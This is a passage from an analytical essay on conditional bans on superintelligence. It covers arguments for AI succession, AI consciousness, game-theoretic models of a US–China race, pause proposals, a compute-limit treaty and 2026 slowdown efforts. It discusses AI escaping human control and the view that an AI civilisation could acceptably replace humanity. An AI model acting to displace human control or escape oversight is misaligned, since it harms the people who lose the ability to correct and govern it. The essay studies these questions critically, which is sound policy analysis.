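|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 9.4% |
| 99% | 94% |

The threshold stays low unless the AI future is almost as good as the human one. Someone who gives the successors a 50% chance of being conscious, and thinks a conscious AI civilisation would be worth 80% as much as a human one, should set *f* at 40% and launch once the risk falls to about 1.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait falls from 29 years to 24, which is a weak argument for building superintelligence whatever the conditions. Barnett's fourth step matters because, if human control isn't worth much by impartial standards, *f* could be close to 1 or even above it, and no risk of displacement would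 then be too high.

The formula counts only the long-term future and ignores the 8 billion people alive now. If AI killed them, that would be a terrible wrong, even if the machines went on to have wonderful lives. If humans instead chose to have fewer children over several centuries while AI systems took over more of the world, that might wrong no one. Much of people's horror at succession is about the killing. But a supporter of succession who accepts this has added the condition that it happen without force.

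### Whether the successors would have lives worth living

The argument fails if nobody is there to enjoy the future. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned of a society full of technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them, comparing it to a Disneyland without children. Whether this would happen depends on what produces consciousness. Functionalists think the right kind of information processing is enough, whatever it runs on. Supporters of integrated information theory think the physical structure matters, and that ordinary digital computers would have almost no consciousness however cleverly they behaved. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with several leading scientific theories of consciousness, mostly functionalist ones. They found that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical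 barrier to building one.

Conscious successors could still value nothing worthwhile. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Barnett's third step makes such an outcome less likely, because AI systems learn from an enormous record of what people care about. But a system can understand a value without having it, as a good con artist understands honesty.

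Other critics reject the moral view that it doesn't matter who inherits the future. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Human Prejudice* that loyalty to humanity isn't like racism. He imagined aliens who are wiser than people and have good reasons to remove them, and thought it would be right to ask anyone who agreed with the aliens which side they were on. This is a convincing defence of people who want humanity to survive. But parents can be loyal to their own children and still think other children matter, so the argument doesn't show that an AI civilisation would be worthless.

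Barnett's conclusion would be much weaker if scientists found that consciousness depends on living cells, or if AI societies running without people kept settling into dull, repetitive goals. Critics who worry about an empty future should change their minds if a well-tested theory implied that AI successors were conscious, and if long experience showed them forming friendships, making art and caring about each other. Scientists can't provide most of this evidence yet, so anyone who wants AI to inherit the world because its life would be good has a reason to wait until they can.

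## Whether the conditions can hold under competition

While a developer that accepts all the conditions waits for safety evidence, public votes and a sharing agreement, a less careful rival could build superintelligence first. The conditions would then hold back only the developers who least needed restraint, and the launch would be more dangerous than if no one had accepted the conditions.

In the United States, people make this argument mostly about China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute warned that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

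### Two countries, two choices

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race fits this description only if the probability of catastrophe is low.

In its model, two countries each choose to build superintelligence or wait. If both wait, nothing changes. If one builds and the system is aligned, the builder gains and the other country loses. If the system is misaligned, both suffer a catastrophe. If both build, each has an equal chance of finishing first. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10 and a catastrophe is worth −90. Each country can then expect these results:

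| What the country and its rival do | 5% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| The country builds, the rival waits | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| The country waits, the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk, a country should build whether or not its rival does, because 5 is better than 0 if the rival waits and −4.5 is better than −14 if the rival builds. Both countries therefore build and end up worse off than if they had both waited. At a 20% risk, a country should wait if its rival waits but build if its rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each country wants to wait as long as it trusts the other to wait too.

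If winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe costs *D*, the game changes when the risk reaches

*p* = *W*/(*W* + *D*).

With the numbers above, this is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. It would be 50% if a catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it were 99 times as bad. The post calls a ratio of nine to one conservative, since a catastrophe would probably mean extinction. That seems right for a country as a whole, but its leaders may have other priorities. One commenter notes that superintelligence could save a leader from dying of old age. By Bostrom's figures, a leader who cared only about their own lifespan would want to build alone at any risk below 97%.

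Each government also acts on its own estimate of the risk. If one government believes the risk is 5% and the other believes it is 20%, the first will build whatever the other does. The second will expect this and build too, so the more optimistic government decides for both. Persuading only Washington or only Beijing of the danger is therefore not enough.

### How much trust waiting requires

At a 20% risk, a country should wait if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will wait too. At a 12% risk it needs to be 81% sure, and at a 50% risk only 11% sure. Katzke and Futerman (2025) use the same reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue that an agreement doesn't need perfect inspections. The more dangerous a race would be, the less certain each side needs to be that the other is keeping its word.

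A government that fears extinction might still race to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. If inspectors could convince it that the chance of China building one was only 5%, it would do better to wait.

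*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the gloomier result that making a catastrophe worse does not discourage a launch. In the table, if the rival builds at a 20% risk, the expected harm from a catastrophe is 18 points whether or not the other country also builds, so that harm can't affect the other country's choice. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds its fire helps to keep the peace. The result is correct for a rival that will build no matter what, but it doesn't apply to one that would wait if others did.

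Supporters of racing often add that their own side would build a safer system. Suppose the careful country's system has a 15% risk and the rival's has a 30% risk. If the rival is certain to build, the careful country's expected payoff is −34 if it waits and −19.5 if it races, so it has a strong reason to race. If the rival would wait, building alone has an expected payoff of −5, so the careful country should wait too. This argument is dangerous because each country probably thinks it is the careful one, and a race also gives both less time to be careful.

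### What changes when one side is ahead

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, one country can have a lead, and a country that pauses can still win, though more slowly. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The results below follow from their formulas if the winner takes everything and the outcome is moderately uncertain. The leader has a 73% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice.

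| Cost of a catastrophe (a safe win is worth 1) | Two equal countries | One country with a 73% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 2 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

In the model, the careful country loses its lead to a careless one only when there is a clear leader and a catastrophe seems moderately bad. If both countries think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning is good, they pause even without trusting each other. But the model is biased toward pausing, because it assumes that a country that pauses and then wins never causes a catastrophe. Two of the model's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the *Statement*.

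*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, similarly finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risk exceeds the advantage of being first. Even then, countries may race. In the report's model, one country always builds AGI, so countries choose between developing it faster and developing it more carefully.

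In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether companies would slow down without being forced to. In their model, two companies care only about profit, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading company's technology is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable.

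This kind of self-restraint would still allow a lot of danger. Suppose two companies' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research. Racing is then more profitable unless it brings a yearly disaster risk of more than 5%. It would still be more profitable at a 4% risk, which is 400 times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable. Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a larger lead before its rival notices.

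### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom distinguishes three ways to pause. In the mildest, the leading developer uses some of its lead for extra safety work. This needs no new laws and is unlikely to become permanent, since it ends when a competitor catches up. But it can't last long if the race is close, and Bostrom thinks any current lead is only a few months.

A government could instead impose a national moratorium, which could last longer but would carry more risk of pointless bureaucracy, military control of AI or a power grab by people inside the government. Bostrom thinks it might be better in theory to allow AGI once it meets safety standards, but says those standards would be difficult to define precisely, which is also a problem for the conditional case.

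An international ban could stop work from moving to another country. It is also the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. Enforcing it might require dangerous global powers, while weak enforcement would leave AI development to the least cooperative states. Bostrom suggests a more limited deal in which the United States and China, if they were about equally advanced, would stop large training runs for a fixed time. Inspectors could check that their biggest data centres were idle.

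### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They fall into roughly four groups:

- The timing could be wrong. An early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore the next ones. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends.
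- The work could move. It might go underground, to less scrupulous developers, or to the armed forces if the rules exempt national security. Countries could cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
- The politics could go badly. A campaign might convince governments that AI is a strategic prize, turn some supporters violent, or lead companies to close ranks and sideline safety researchers. It could also produce rules that add paperwork without making anyone safer.
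- A successful pause could be harmful in itself. It might cause a recession that leaves people fighting over limited resources, or prolong dangers that better AI could reduce. It could also create a totalitarian system of control, or never end.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these problems, and no single pause could have all of them. For example, a pause enforced strictly enough to be totalitarian would probably stop most cheating. A race could also cause several of these problems, such as military control and conflict between countries.

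His explanation of how a pause could become permanent is more worrying for the conditional case. Governments could put off a launch each time the date arrived, as people who want to swim often put off getting into cold water. The people in charge might also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by the time those decades had passed, another healthy group would have replaced them.

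### A proposed international agreement

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country would catch up in perhaps two years if both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere.

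The agreement would limit the computing power that developers use to train AI:

| Number of operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the pause threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could still make narrow ones, such as software for self-driving cars.

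To enforce this, governments would track new AI chips from the factory and search for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt their projects if necessary.

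The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the plan would fail otherwise, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and might eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them.

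Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, cost companies and investors money, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers they could abuse. They say political support for it doesn't exist yet, so they suggest introducing it in stages. They also think AI progress could make the plan less effective. The limits would work best if they took effect before anyone had trained a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise have to control how people used that system too.

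Katzke and Futerman expect an agreement to need little enforcement, since no rational country would want to restart such a dangerous race. This assumes that every government thinks the danger is serious. A government that puts the risk at 1% might see a good reason to cheat.

### Counting the costs of a long pause

Scher and colleagues think a pause might have to last decades. If superintelligence could prevent a third of all deaths, each year of delay would allow about 21 million preventable deaths. A 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so a pause that removed this whole risk would prevent more deaths than it allowed if it lasted less than about 39 years. If it only halved the risk, the limit would be about 19 years. This calculation ignores future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for a longer pause. It also ignores how many years of life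 each person would gain. Finally, it assumes that the cures would arrive as soon as someone launched a superintelligence, which makes waiting look worse than it is.

It is harder to measure how much more power an agreement would give governments. Scher and colleagues argue that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the export of dangerous technology, and that without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That would be a worse concentration of power than the agreement would create. But the inspectors would get their powers immediately, while nobody knows whether anyone will soon build a superintelligence that people can control. A reasonable compromise would be to give those powers an expiry date, so that governments would have to justify renewing them.

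### The attempts to slow down in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fudenberg and Koh. That month Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. One would expect this in a trust dilemma, where each company would like to slow down if the others did.

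In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require AI companies to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have independent evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training runs, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the proposals deal mainly with risk. They don't address whether the public agrees to superintelligence or shares in the gains. But evaluators inside companies would make it harder to hide progress, which should make restraint easier to sustain.

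Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, while smaller experiments continued. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which supports the objection that one careful company can't do much alone. A delay can still show rivals that a company is willing to make a sacrifice, though six weeks is a small one. OpenAI's pause in September was shorter, lasting less than two weeks.

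Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The criticism has some merit, because large companies can afford assessments and outside tests more easily than small ones. But the waiting period would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's own.

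### Washington and Beijing

The US government's position is inconsistent. Trump told Reuters in early November that "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they don't leave the country far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His administration says it wants global dominance in AI, yet it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites this as a sign that Washington isn't fully committed to racing.

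The same paper finds little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. It cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that Americans created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Alibaba's plans are evidence against this, though a company's ambitions aren't the same as a government's.

In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. A government gives up very little by publishing an essay, and Beijing may have other reasons to want its rival to slow down. But if Chinese leaders believe the warning, they are more likely to be in a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma.

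Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have taken the risk more seriously since 2023, citing President Biden's order on AI safety, an international declaration and new safety institutes. The trend is less steady than they suggest, because Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, has challenged the idea that a race is inevitable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Wang, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt warned that officials who feared defeat might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, and called the result "global Russian roulette". They proposed that countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that aimed for dominance. Such threats could partly make up for the lack of trust, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that cyberattacks might not stop a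 project, and that bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war.

Believing that a race is inevitable can also cause one. At a 20% risk, a country should wait if it thinks its rival has a 60% chance of waiting, and build if it thinks the chance is only 30%. Anyone who convinces both governments that a race is certain therefore gives both a good reason to build. Wang's own statement in November that superintelligence "is arriving" could have this effect.

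### Conditions that get in each other's way

Even without a race, meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Public consent takes time. Two votes held a year apart, for example, would take longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues think the United States would gain by pausing alone. A country with a short lead can therefore consult its public properly only if its rivals agree to wait.

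Secrecy makes it harder to include the public. Developers need to protect their models from theft, and governments may want to hide their progress, but people can't give informed consent to a project they know nothing about. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence built in a race would necessarily be built quickly, in secret and without public input. If so, a country that raced to protect democracy would have to bypass it on an extremely important decision.

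Secrecy might not protect the lead. Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals will keep up if spies can steal the leader's research, and may attack before the project is finished if they can't. But if rivals depend on stolen research, a pause by the leader would slow them too, which weakens the usual argument against pausing alone.

Inspections involve a similar trade-off, because they can reveal military secrets as well as cheating. Katzke and Futerman expect the trade-off to be manageable for superintelligence, since training one would need huge data centres that are hard to hide. Countries could also keep military computers at separate sites. Inspections would stop working if better algorithms let developers train a superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

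A ban could also block the evidence needed to lift it. Scientists will have trouble agreeing that a powerful system is safe if nobody is allowed to build anything close to it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system, but Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building that system. A single, internationally monitored project could address this problem by building systems one at a time, each slightly stronger than the last. Scher and colleagues list such a project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban.

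### Whether the conditions amount to a ban

There is a good case that the conditions would amount to a ban in practice. Scientists would have to agree that the risk is low, the public would have to approve, countries would have to settle how to share the gains, and rivals would have to wait throughout. Failure to meet any one of these conditions would stop the launch. Opponents who couldn't win a vote for a permanent ban could keep demanding more evidence instead. Even an honest process might take 30 years, and most people who are 70 when it starts would die before it finished.

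Supporters can answer that progress on one condition often helps with another. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing becomes easier when there is less to gain from winning, and an agreement to share the gains would reduce what the winner keeps. In the simple game, if the winner had to give up half its prize, both countries would prefer to wait once the risk reached about 5%, rather than 10%. Waiting would give them time for votes and safety research. Inspectors who had spent years checking the pause would also have the experience to monitor a launch.

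The conditions currently amount to a ban on launching superintelligence, because nobody has met them. Whether they remain a ban depends partly on how clearly their supporters define what would satisfy them. Scher and colleagues suggest several years of success in solving alignment problems, a scientific consensus on the methods, and strong controls on misuse, but leave the details open. Governments could settle those details before a pause began, including who would judge the evidence and how often. That would make it harder for governments to keep postponing a launch once the conditions were met, and for companies to claim success early.
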